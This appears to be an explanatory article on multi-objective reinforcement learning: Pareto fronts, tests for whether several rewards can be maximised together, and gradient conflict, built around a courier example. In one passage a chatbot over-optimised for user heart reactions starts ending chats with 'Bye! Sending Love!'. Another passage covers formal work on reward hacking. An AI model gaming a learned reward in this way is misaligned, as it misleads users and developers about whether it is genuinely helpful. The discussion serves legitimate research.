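# Reinforcement learning with several reward sources: Pareto trade-offs when not all can be maximised

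## Policies, returns and Pareto dominance

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program, or a robot that a program controls) learns by trial and error to act so that it collects as much reward as possible. In the standard version, the reward is a single number. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives several rewards, each from its own source. For example, a car may need to arrive quickly and save fuel, or an assistant may have two employers. Sometimes one policy, or way of acting, is best for every source. Often, though, increasing one source's reward reduces another's, so it is unclear what "the best policy" means. Pareto dominance, an idea from economics, partly resolves this by ruling out any policy that could be improved for one source without making another worse off.

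### One reward

The standard model of a task that unfolds over time is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a probability distribution over starting states, and a reward for each step. For a courier, the state might be the current street corner, the parcels still in the van and the time left, and an action might be the next turn. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

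A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule for acting: $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state, and a stochastic policy leaves something to chance. The expected return of a policy is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

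$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 10. In a task that ends after a fixed number of steps, one can usually add the rewards without discounting them.

With one reward, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) start from this classical theorem in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. With several rewards, this guarantee can fail, depending on how one trades them off.

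### Several rewards

Now replace the single reward by a list with one entry per source, $\mathbf{r}(s,a) = (r_1(s,a), \dots, r_n(s,a))$, and leave everything else alone. The result is a *multi-objective Markov decision process*. Each policy now earns a *return vector*:

$$\mathbf{J}(\pi) = \big(J_1(\pi), \dots, J_n(\pi)\big), \qquad J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

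Any conflict between the $n$ entries arises because a single sequence of actions produces them all. The courier cannot drive one route for one client and a different route for the other at the same time.

The *attainable set* collects every return vector that some permitted policy achieves:

$$\mathcal{J} = \{\mathbf{J}(\pi) : \pi \in \Pi\}$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of permitted policies, which the designer chooses. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that patients would probably object to a treatment plan that picks their medicine at random. A designer who agrees will leave stochastic policies out of $\Pi$, which may shrink the attainable set.

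The *ideal point* lists the best return each source could get if the agent served that source alone:

$$J_i^{*} = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J_i(\pi), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n$$

Each entry of the ideal point may come from a different policy, so there may be no single policy that reaches it. Some authors call it the utopia point, though usage varies slightly. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) defines a utopia point as any vector whose entries are upper bounds on the attainable returns, so its entries may be higher than the exact maxima.

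To compare two return vectors, go entry by entry. The vector $\mathbf{x}$ *Pareto-dominates* $\mathbf{y}$ if it is at least as good for every source and strictly better for at least one:

$$\mathbf{x} \succ_P \mathbf{y} \iff x_i \ge y_i \text{ for all } i, \text{ and } x_j > y_j \text{ for some } j$$

The *Pareto front* is what remains of the attainable set after one has struck out every vector that some other attainable vector dominates:

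$$\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{J}) = \{\mathbf{x} \in \mathcal{J} : \text{there is no } \mathbf{y} \in \mathcal{J} \text{ with } \mathbf{y} \succ_P \mathbf{x}\}$$

A policy whose return vector lies on the front is *Pareto-optimal*. (Roijers and colleagues define the front as a set of policies, Kubo and colleagues as a set of return vectors. The two definitions come apart only when different policies earn the same vector: those are several policies but one point.)

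### The courier

A courier works for two clients and has time for one of four routes. Each route gives each client a certain reward. In a slack version of the problem, the courier has more time, and a fifth route, E, becomes possible.

| Route | Return for Client 1 | Return for Client 2 | Routes that dominate it, A–D only | Routes that dominate it once E is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | none | E |
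| B | 0 | 10 | none | E |
| C | 4 | 4 | none | E |
| D | 3 | 3 | C | C and E |
| E | 10 | 10 | not available | none |

This decision process has one state, and each route is an action. The task ends when the courier gets back, so the return is just the reward and discounting has no effect.

In the four-route version, C gives each client 4 and D gives each client 3, so C dominates D. A route would have to give Client 1 at least 10 to dominate A, and no other route does. Likewise, no other route gives Client 2 the 10 needed to dominate B. A route would have to give both clients at least 4 to dominate C, but A gives Client 2 nothing, B gives Client 1 nothing, and D gives both less than 4. The Pareto front is therefore (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), provided the courier must pick one route and can't choose between routes at random.

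C is on the front even though its returns add up to only 8, compared with 10 for A or B, because dominance does not depend on totals. It does not depend on fairness either, so A and B are also on the front.

The ideal point is (10, 10), and none of the routes A to D reaches it. With more time, the agent can take route E, which does. E dominates all the other routes, so the Pareto front shrinks to a single point. The clients' preferences and the rewards for A to D have not changed. Whether two rewards conflict therefore depends on what the agent can do as well as on the rewards themselves.

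The words "strictly better for at least one" in the definition affect which routes count as dominated. Suppose another route returned (9, 0). A dominates it because A gives Client 1 more and Client 2 the same. If the definition required a gain for every client, this wasteful route would be undominated in the four-route problem, since no route there gives Client 1 more than 9 and Client 2 more than 0. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on using a language model to help people explore trade-offs, uses the standard term "weakly nondominated" for vectors that pass only this weaker test.

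### Why some pairs stay unranked

Client 1 alone would rank the four routes A, C, D, B. Client 2 alone would rank them B, C, D, A. Each ranking is complete because any two numbers can be compared. Dominance ranks a pair of routes only when the two clients' rankings of that pair don't conflict. Of the six pairs formed by A, B, C and D, only C and D meet this condition. Adding E gives ten pairs, of which dominance ranks five. Because dominance can leave pairs unranked, it is called a *partial* ordering.

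Even with a single reward, one policy can be better than another from one starting state and worse from a different one, so requiring a policy to do at least as well from every starting state also gives only a partial ordering. Roijers and colleagues note that fixing the starting state, or averaging over the starting distribution, removes this problem. With several rewards, policies can still be unranked after this step, as A and B are even when the courier's starting state is fixed.

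Adding reward sources generally leaves fewer pairs of policies in which one dominates the other. For example, if we add a third client who gets 1 from D and 0 from C, C no longer dominates D.

An advantage of dominance is that it uses only each client's own ordering of the policies and never compares one client's units with the other's, so multiplying all of Client 1's rewards by a hundred changes none of the results. Roijers and colleagues also show that any scoring rule that always gives a higher score when one source's reward increases and the others stay the same will rank a dominating policy above the one it dominates. The courier can therefore rule out D before anyone has chosen the further rule needed to decide among A, B and C.

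Roijers and colleagues think it is hard to find a sensible rule that breaks this condition. One candidate is a strong dislike of inequality, which might lead someone to prefer (3, 3) to (10, 3) because the gap is smaller. The natural fix is to add equality to the vector as another reward source, so that neither option dominates the other.

### Where the ideas come from

Ehrgott (2012), in *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization*, traces Pareto optimality to the economist Vilfredo Pareto's 1906 manual of political economy, although textbooks often give the date as 1896. Pareto used "ophelimity" to mean the satisfaction a person gets, and described a society as being at "maximum ophelimity" when every small move away from its position pleases some members and hurts others.

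Optimisation theory adopted the same idea in the early 1950s without using Pareto's name. Tjalling Koopmans, writing on production in 1951, called such points "efficient", and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker borrowed the term that year for problems with several functions to maximise. The phrase "Pareto optimum" had appeared a year earlier in a book on welfare economics by Ian Little, but Ehrgott found no mathematical journal article that used it before 1970. This is why the literature uses "efficient", "noninferior", "nondominated", "admissible" and "Pareto-optimal" to mean the same thing.

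Dynamic programming is the standard way to solve a Markov decision process, which models a task that unfolds over time. It works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, several researchers extended dynamic programming to lists of rewards. One of them, D. J. White, gave an example in 1982 with a single state and three actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), which has the same structure as the courier's choice between routes A, B and C. *Vector-Valued Dynamic Programming* (1983) gave general definitions of the sets of Pareto-maximal returns and policies, and its results hold for Markov decision processes.

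By the time the survey by Roijers and colleagues first appeared in 2013, the literature had grown but was scattered, and few papers explained why a vector of rewards was needed at all. The survey addressed that question by challenging the "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward can express any goal. Combining the rewards into one number may always be possible in principle, but Roijers and colleagues describe cases where doing so in advance is unwise or infeasible. For instance, a transport authority might price pollution by the cost of tradable credits, which keeps changing daily long after the planning is done. Or a committee may be in charge, and its members may disagree about the weights.

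### Three kinds of reward source

The definitions above apply regardless of what supplies the entries of the vector. But the source matters to anyone using the result, because it determines who could settle a trade-off and how far to trust the numbers.

The entries may be *several objectives of one person*. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter who cares about travel time, cost, comfort and reliability. The car is often faster and more comfortable than the subway, but it costs more and, in a congested city, is less reliable. The commuter may struggle to say how many minutes a comfortable seat is worth, but only their own preferences matter. Much current training of language models also fits here. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who reward a model for correct answers and also for keeping them short or in the right format, and who mostly add the rewards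 together.

The entries may instead belong to *several people*. Farmers below a reservoir want it to store water through winter and spring and release it in the irrigation season, while people on the shore want the level to stay within a narrow band. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, model this kind of case with shared states, actions and transition probabilities, and a separate reward function for each person. They also note that in the easy case where some policies are optimal for everyone, Pareto optimality already requires choosing one of them. In the slack courier problem, A and E are both optimal for Client 1, and B and E are both optimal for Client 2, so only E is optimal for both.

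People can also disagree about the facts. In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), the people an agent works for are its *principals*, and each has their own model of the agent's task. Each entry of the return vector is then an expectation under the probabilities that the corresponding principal believes.

Finally, the entries may be the outputs of *learned reward models*, neural networks trained on human judgements to score an agent's behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot against three of them. One scored helpfulness and another safety, both based on expert annotators' judgements, and the third predicted whether a user would react to a message with a heart. The third model distils the reactions of many users, so the kinds of entry can overlap. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes separate reward models for helpfulness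 and safety. Each general query belongs to either the helpfulness data or the safety data, and only the matching model scores the answer. The two rewards can therefore compete only because one policy has to produce all the answers.

Learned scores are estimates, so an agent can raise them without doing what their designers intended. When Han and colleagues optimised a chatbot too strongly for heart reactions, it began ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" A policy that dominates another on the reward models' scores may therefore not be better for the people whose judgements were used to train those models.

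Han and colleagues also found that hearts tended to correlate positively with helpfulness and negatively with safety, and that giving hearts more weight in training lowered both the helpfulness and the safety scores. These findings do not by themselves show that the rewards conflict. In the courier example, the two clients' returns are negatively correlated across routes A to D, and remain so when E is included, yet E gives each client its maximum return.

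## Testing whether all the rewards can be maximised at once

As route E showed, a designer has to look at what the agent can do, as well as the reward functions, to tell whether a problem contains a trade-off. Papers often skip this step. *PA2D-MORL* (2026), which presents a method for finding Pareto-optimal policies, introduces the Pareto front by saying that multiple objectives generally can't be optimised simultaneously. That is a fair generalisation, but a small problem with a known model can be tested exactly, using only one more calculation than finding the ideal point.

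### The sum test

First solve the problem once for each source, using only that source's reward. This gives the best separate returns $J_1^*, \dots, J_n^*$, which make up the ideal point. Then add the rewards together, treat the total as a single reward, and solve once more:

$$S^* = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i(\pi)$$

Some policy reaches the ideal point exactly when

$$S^* = \sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^*$$

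To see why, call $J_i^* - J_i(\pi)$ the shortfall of policy $\pi$ for source $i$. It is never negative, because no policy earns source $i$ more than $J_i^*$. If the two sums are equal, the policy that earns $S^*$ has shortfalls that add up to zero. Non-negative numbers that add up to zero are all zero, so this policy gives every source its best return. Conversely, a policy that reaches the ideal point earns a total of $\sum_i J_i^*$, and no policy can earn more, so $S^*$ equals that total. (The proof assumes that the maxima exist. They do if there are finitely many states and actions, later rewards are discounted, and $\Pi$ contains all policies or all deterministic ones.)

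With route E, the courier's maximum rewards from each source add up to 10 + 10 = 20, and E earns a total of 20, so there is no trade-off. Without E, the separate maximums still add up to 20, but the best total is 10, from A or B, so the courier has to make a trade-off.

The size of the gap also puts a lower limit on the largest loss to any one client. Without E, every policy has a total shortfall of at least 10, so at least one of the two clients must lose 5 or more. A courier who tosses a coin between A and B reaches this limit, because each client gets 5 on average and loses 5.

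The test gives the same yes or no for any positive weights, because the weighted shortfalls add up to zero only if each is zero. Using the plain sum therefore doesn't assume that the clients matter equally. The size of the gap does depend on the units. Halving Client 1's rewards shrinks it from 10 to 5, but no positive weight can reduce it to zero.

If no deterministic policy that looks only at the current state reaches the ideal point, then no policy that uses chance or memory reaches it either. This is because each calculation in the test involves a single reward, so the classical theorem that Roijers and colleagues start from applies, and a deterministic policy that looks only at the current state is enough.

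This is a special feature of the ideal point. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs (Technical Report)* (2019) studies the more general question of whether a policy can achieve a given point, and separates the version that allows chance and memory from the version that doesn't. In the four-route problem, the entries of the target (5, 5) add up to the best total, 10. No single route achieves this target, but the coin toss does. Such targets require solving a different problem. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) shows how to do this when each target is a probability of reaching certain states. It uses linear programming to decide in polynomial time whether one policy meets all the targets, and to construct such a policy if one exists.

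### The same test, state by state

The sum test shows only whether the rewards conflict. A second version shows where. Let $Q_i^*(s,a)$ be the return from source $i$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible for that source. Let $V_i^*(s)$ be the highest of these values in state $s$. The actions that achieve it are the optimal actions for source $i$ in that state.

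*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the rule for one reward: a policy is optimal exactly when, in each state, it uses only that state's optimal actions. If only the return from the starting distribution matters, states that the policy never visits drop out, because a policy's shortfall is the sum of what its individual actions cost:

$$J_i^* - J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big(V_i^*(s_t) - Q_i^*(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

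No term on the right is negative, so the shortfall is zero only if the policy never takes an action that is suboptimal for source $i$. The ideal point is therefore attainable exactly when some policy takes only actions that are optimal for every source in every state it visits.

In the four-route problem, A is the only optimal action for Client 1 and B is the only one for Client 2, so no action is optimal for both. Once E is available, it is optimal for both clients.

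With more than one state, an action can be optimal for every reward at the start and still make it impossible to maximise them all. Suppose the courier can leave the depot by a ring road, which earns both clients the full 10, or by a main road, which leads to a junction. Turning left at the junction earns Client 1 10 and Client 2 nothing, and turning right does the reverse. Both roads are optimal for Client 1, since the main road followed by a left turn also earns 10, and both are optimal for Client 2, since a right turn does the same. But the clients share no optimal action at the junction, so a courier who takes the main road can no longer satisfy both.

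The full procedure first deletes every action that is suboptimal for at least one source. It then deletes every action that might lead to a state with no actions left, and repeats this second step until nothing changes. If every possible starting state still has an action, the remaining actions are the jointly optimal ones. In the example, this deletes both turns at the junction, then the main road, and leaves the ring road.

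The test also has a geometric form. The occupancy measure $d_\pi(s,a)$ records how often policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, counting later steps for less. Every return is linear in it:

$$J_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, r_i(s,a)$$

The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat sides. Alamdari and colleagues use this polytope as the space of options for a group to vote on. Each reward reaches its maximum at a corner of the polytope or along a whole edge or face. All the rewards can be maximised at once exactly when these sets of maximising points share a point. In the slack courier problem, Client 1's return is highest all along the edge from A to E and Client 2's along the edge from B to E, so both are highest at E, where the edges meet.

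### What allows joint maximisation and what rules it out

Small changes to the courier problem show the main causes of harmony and conflict.

| Version of the problem | Separate bests | Sum of separate bests | Best total | Policy that is best for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes A–D | 10 and 10 | 20 | 10 | none |
| Routes A–E | 10 and 10 | 20 | 20 | E |
| A–D, with each client's reward capped at 4 | 4 and 4 | 8 | 8 | C |
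| A–D, with a separate van for each client | 10 and 10 | 20 | 20 | A for Client 1's van, B for Client 2's |
| A–D, with Client 2's reward set to twice Client 1's | 10 and 20 | 30 | 30 | A |
| A–D, with Client 2's reward set to minus Client 1's | 10 and 0 | 10 | 0 | none |

The simplest case is that of *equivalent* rewards, which put all policies in the same order. Doubling a reward is an obvious example. A less obvious one is *potential-based shaping*, which designers use to give an agent hints about its progress. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state and adds to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

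$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole run, the potentials added and subtracted at each step cancel, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $\Phi(s_0)$ is the potential of the starting state. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) points out that the policy doesn't affect the starting state, so the ordering of policies stays the same. If the task ends after a fixed number of steps, the final states need a potential of zero. For example, if the courier's depot has a potential of 2, shaping changes Client 1's returns on routes A to D from 10, 0, 4 and 3 to 8, −2, 2 and 1.

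*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) lists the only three ways in which two rewards can differ and still be equivalent in a given environment: positive scaling, potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's expected reward.

Rewards can also be compatible because they depend on *separate choices*. With two vans, the courier can send one along A and the other along B, and neither client has a reason to care about the other's van. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room's reward is non-negative, and cleaning one room doesn't prevent the robot from cleaning another. Cleaning all three is therefore best for any two people, even if they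 value the rooms differently.

*Slack* can have the same effect, as it does with route E. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) describes a robot that can call an operator to return it to its starting position. One reward source is the robot's task, and the other penalises each reset. If the robot can do its task as well as possible without any resets, a single policy maximises both. But if a machine works better after regular maintenance, there is a trade-off between its output and maintenance costs.

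Finally, a reward may *saturate*, or stop rising once the outcome is good enough. Capping each client's reward at 4 makes route C best for both, even though the routes are unchanged. Saturation only helps if some outcome is good enough for every reward at once. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, gave simulated humanoid robots fixed bonuses for keeping quantities such as hip height, energy use and stride length within target ranges. Some combinations of ranges were impossible to meet, such as the lowest energy use with the longest stride.

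That example also points to the most common cause of forced trade-offs, a *shared budget* of time, energy or money. If each client needs the van for eight hours and the driver works for ten, no policy can fully serve both. The other main cause is *opposed rewards*. If one source gains exactly what the other loses, their total is the same for every policy, so both can be maximised at once only if each source's return is also the same under every policy. No policy then dominates any other, so every policy is Pareto-optimal.

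### Agreeing on the best policy and agreeing on everything

Two reward sources can have the same best policy but rank most of the others differently. In the slack courier problem, E is best for both clients, but they disagree about the five pairs of routes in which neither route dominates the other.

This happens easily with the cleaning robot. Suppose the first person values each room at 1, and the second values the attic at 1 and the other two rooms at 0. Both are best off if the robot cleans everything. But if it has to choose between the attic alone and the other two rooms, the first person prefers the two rooms and the second prefers the attic. If the second person instead values the attic and bedroom at 1 each and the kitchen at 0, the two people never have opposite preferences between any two combinations of rooms. They still don't agree completely, because only the first cares whether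 the robot cleans the kitchen.

Having the same optimal policies is a much looser condition on two rewards than equivalence. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that one can choose any new value for each state and lower the rewards of suboptimal actions at will, as long as the same actions remain optimal. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that this freedom disappears if a single bonus must preserve the optimal policies of *any* reward it is added to. Such a bonus must earn the same expected return under every policy, so adding it leaves the whole ordering of policies unchanged.

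The difference matters because agents often don't find the best policy. If training stops early, what counts is how the sources rank the mediocre policies that the agent actually finds. Skalse and colleagues therefore ask when two rewards agree on every comparison. They are interested in a designer who trains an agent on a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, and they call two rewards *hackable* if there are permitted policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

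$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If there is no such reversed pair, the rewards are unhackable. A reward is *trivial* if it gives every permitted policy the same return. A set of policies is *open* if the agent can slightly change the action probabilities of any policy in the set, in any direction, and stay inside the set. For example, the policies that give every action a positive probability form an open set. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of permitted policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable must be equivalent.

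The proof is short if the agent may pick a policy at random at the start and then stick to it. Suppose two non-trivial rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite ways. Then some policy is best for both rewards, since otherwise the best policy for one and the best for the other would be ranked in opposite ways. Likewise, some policy is worst for both. A mixture follows this best policy with probability $\lambda$ and this worst policy with probability $1 - \lambda$. Any policy $\pi$ earns the same as the mixture with $\lambda = \alpha$ under the first reward, and the same as the mixture with $\lambda = \beta$ under the second. If $\alpha$ were smaller than $\beta$, a mixture with $\lambda$ between them would earn more than $\pi$ under the first reward and less under the second, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out $\alpha$ being larger. So $\alpha$ and $\beta$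 are equal for every policy, and both rewards rank the policies by this number.

This argument fails for policies that look only at the current state. An agent in a hallway that picks a direction and sticks to it behaves differently from one that chooses left or right again at every step. For these policies, Skalse and colleagues instead rely on returns being linear in the occupancy measure. Unless two linear functions increase in the same direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other.

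The theorem also applies to policies close to the optimum. In the slack courier problem, a courier who takes E nine times out of ten and A otherwise earns (10, 9) on average. Replacing A with B gives (9, 10). The clients rank these two policies in opposite order, even though each policy is within 1 of the best return for both clients. Reversed pairs are therefore almost unavoidable when policies can be randomised, and finding one is no evidence that the rewards can't all be maximised at once.

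For finite sets of policies, such as the deterministic ones, Skalse and colleagues' companion theorem stated by contrast that any reward has a second, non-trivial reward that is unhackable with it but not equivalent, provided that at least two of the policies have different occupancy measures. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem needs a slightly stronger condition, which is that the occupancy measures do not all lie on one line. For example, if the courier may choose only A or B, every reward ranks A higher, ranks B higher or is trivial, so two non-trivial rewards are either equivalent or reversed. The 2026 paper restates the theorem with the stronger condition and calls the correction minor.

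### Telling a real trade-off from poor learning

The tests above require the true maxima. In a large problem, where the agent learns by training a neural network, the designer sees only the returns that training reached, which may fall short of the maxima. If the agents trained on single rewards do badly, the sum of their returns will be too low, and the designer may miss a real conflict. If the agent trained on the total reward does badly, the designer may see a conflict where none exists.

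The second error is a serious possibility. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2024) note in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that maximising a weighted sum leads to a Pareto-optimal policy when the agent stores a separate entry for each state, but tends to get stuck in local optima when the agent uses neural networks. Munn and colleagues compared PPO, a standard training method, with a modified version that keeps less important rewards from interfering with more important ones. On a standard humanoid task, the modified version raised the average total reward from about 277 to 330, so 277 was not the maximum, and using it in the sum test would have exaggerated any conflict. The modified version did better on 10 of 13 standard tasks.

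Researchers often look for conflict in the gradients instead. The gradient $g_i$ of a return is the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises that return fastest. Two gradients conflict if the angle between them is greater than 90 degrees, or equivalently if $g_i \cdot g_j < 0$, so that a small step along one lowers the other return. (Kim and colleagues use a different definition, in which the conflict is between one source's gradient and the combined update that the agent actually makes.)

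Such a conflict is only local evidence. Take the slack courier problem with just routes A, B and E, and let the parameters be the three probabilities. These must add up to 1, so one subtracts the average from each client's list of rewards to get the gradients:

$$g_1 = \tfrac{10}{3}(1, -2, 1), \qquad g_2 = \tfrac{10}{3}(-2, 1, 1)$$

The angle between the two clients' gradients is 120 degrees at every policy, even though E is best for both clients. The gradients conflict because Client 1 would like less of B and Client 2 would like less of A. A step along the sum of the gradients moves the policy towards E and improves both returns.

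Measured conflict also varies with things that have little to do with the goals themselves:

- **Network size.** *PiKE* (2025), on mixing training data from several tasks, reports that conflicts are common in small language models but rare in large-scale language-model training.
- **Training method.** *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) finds that the gradients of different tasks interfere much more when a language model learns by imitating expert answers than when it learns by reinforcement.
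- **Noise.** *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025), which tests its method on ten robot-arm tasks, describes conflicts as especially common in reinforcement learning and attributes this to its randomness.
- **Shared parameters.** *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) considers a policy that is told which task it faces. Such a policy could in principle act differently in each task, so the tasks need not compete, but the gradients can still clash because all the tasks use the same parameters.

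A better question than whether two gradients conflict is whether *any* small step would improve every return. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) answers it by finding the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients:

$$\min_{\alpha}\Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i g_i\Big\|^2 \quad \text{with } \alpha_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

If the minimum is above zero, the shortest vector is a direction that improves every return. If it is zero, the gradients cancel out, no step improves all the returns at first order, and the policy is called *Pareto-stationary*. Dai's planning algorithm for known environments does a similar check with a linear program that also keeps the probabilities valid. The algorithm moves the policy in a common direction of improvement until none is left. Dai treats the result as a local Pareto optimum, meaning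 no nearby policy dominates it.

Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, recall that every Pareto-optimal solution is Pareto-stationary, but a Pareto-stationary solution is guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal only under further assumptions. When minimising losses, for example, it is enough that all of them are strictly convex, or bowl-shaped. The returns of a neural network policy generally have no such shape. *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) adds that some training methods can stop where the gradients cancel, even though each return, taken alone, could still improve.

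The courier example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the agent gives each route a score and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The gradient for a route's score is the route's probability times the difference between its reward and the current average. An agent that takes A and B about half the time each, and almost never takes E, earns (5, 5). For Client 1, the gradient is 2.5 for A, −2.5 for B and almost 0 for E. For Client 2, it is −2.5, 2.5 and almost 0. The two gradients are almost exactly opposed, which looks like a perfect trade-off, although E would double both returns. In the four-route problem, the same policy has practically the same gradients, and there the trade-off is real. The sum test can distinguish the two problems, but no local measurement at this policy can do so reliably.

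Rewards can also appear to conflict because the policy class is too narrow. Suppose each parcel belongs to one of the clients, and the best turn is left for Client 1's parcels and right for Client 2's. A courier who can read the labels serves both clients perfectly, but one who can't read them cannot. The sum test therefore fails for policies that ignore the label, even though a policy that reads it can maximise both rewards. A network that is too small can cause the same problem. *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) lists insufficient shared capacity, alongside poorly aligned objectives, as a reason why training on several tasks at once can make a model worse at some of them.

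A designer who sees an apparent trade-off can give the agent a larger network, more information, more exploration and longer training, and try a different training method. If the gap closes, the trade-off was not real. Munn and colleagues found that when the robots' target ranges were compatible, gradient conflict fell during training with their method.

A gap that remains after all this doesn't prove there is a trade-off, because the next attempt might close it. Proving a trade-off requires an upper bound on what any policy could earn, such as one set by the number of hours in the driver's day. Proving that there is no trade-off is easier, because one policy that maximises every reward is enough, however it was found. If each source gives a reward of at most 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.9$, no return can exceed 10, so a policy that earns 10 from every source proves that there is no trade-off.

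## Which combinations of returns can be reached

The return vectors that the agent can reach depend on the kinds of policy the designer permits. In the four-route problem, tossing a coin between A and B gives each client 5 on average, which is more than the 4 that each gets from C. Route C is therefore on the Pareto front only if the designer forbids random choices.

A courier who takes A with probability $p$ and B otherwise earns $(10p,\ 10(1-p))$ on average. These points fill the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), which is the whole front if the designer allows routes to be chosen at random. The attainable set then grows from four points to a triangle with corners at A, B and D. Route C lies inside the triangle even though it dominates D, so a corner of the attainable set can be a bad policy. If route E is available, choosing at random does not change the front, because E still dominates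 everything else.

These returns are averages over many tosses, and on any single trip one client gets nothing. Whether the clients should care about the average is a separate question, to be settled when choosing a rule.

### Why averages are attainable

In a task with many steps, an agent can average the returns of two policies by tossing a coin at the start and following the chosen policy to the end, as in the proof about hackable rewards. If the designer permits all such mixtures, including those with biased coins, the attainable set is *convex*, which means it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

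But this agent has to remember the toss. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that policies that look only at the current state also have convex attainable sets. They note that researchers had thought for more than a decade that these sets were irregularly shaped.

The shorter of their two proofs uses the occupancy measure $d(s,a)$, the discounted count of how often a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. For every policy, $d$ is non-negative and satisfies one equation per state:

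$$\sum_a d(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, d(s',a')$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and $P(s \mid s',a')$ is the probability of moving to $s$ after taking action $a'$ in state $s'$. The left side is the discounted time spent in $s$, and the right side counts the ways of getting there. Conversely, any non-negative $d$ that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of a policy that looks only at the current state:

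$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_b d(s,b)}$$

(In states that the policy never visits, the denominator is zero and any action will do.)

The equations are linear, so the average of two solutions is also a solution, and some policy that looks only at the current state has that average as its occupancy measure. Returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so this policy earns the average of the two return vectors. L. C. M. Kallenberg established the key step, that occupancy measures form a convex set, in 1983, so researchers could have used this older theory to correct the misconception that the shapes were irregular.

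The same equations hold for a policy with memory. If policies can choose actions at random, then for any policy with memory there is a memoryless one with the same occupancy measure and the same returns, so memory adds nothing to the attainable set.

Averaging two policies' occupancy measures generally gives a different policy from averaging their action probabilities. Suppose a courier starts at Client 1's depot, where each day's work earns Client 1 a reward of 1. On any day, the courier can instead move permanently to Client 2's depot, where every day, including the first, earns Client 2 a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying forever earns the two clients discounted returns of (10, 0), and moving at once earns (0, 10). Averaging the action probabilities gives a courier who stays with probability one half each day, which earns only about (0.91, 9.09) because the courier soon moves.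 Averaging the occupancy measures earns (5, 5). Staying forever has a discounted count of 10 for "stay", and moving at once has a count of 1 for "move", so the averages are 5 and 0.5. The resulting policy stays with probability 5/5.5, or about 0.91, each day.

Lu and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, a discount factor below 1 and a task that runs forever. Their result holds for a single starting state or a distribution over starting states.

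### Flat sides and deterministic corners

The occupancy measures form a polytope, and the returns are a linear function of the occupancy measure, so the attainable set is also a polytope, with flat sides and finitely many corners. Each corner is the unique maximum of some weighted sum of the returns, if the weights may be negative. In the courier's triangle, for example, D is the unique maximum when both weights are −1. A weighted sum of rewards is a single reward, and for any single reward some deterministic policy is optimal, so each corner can be reached by a deterministic policy.

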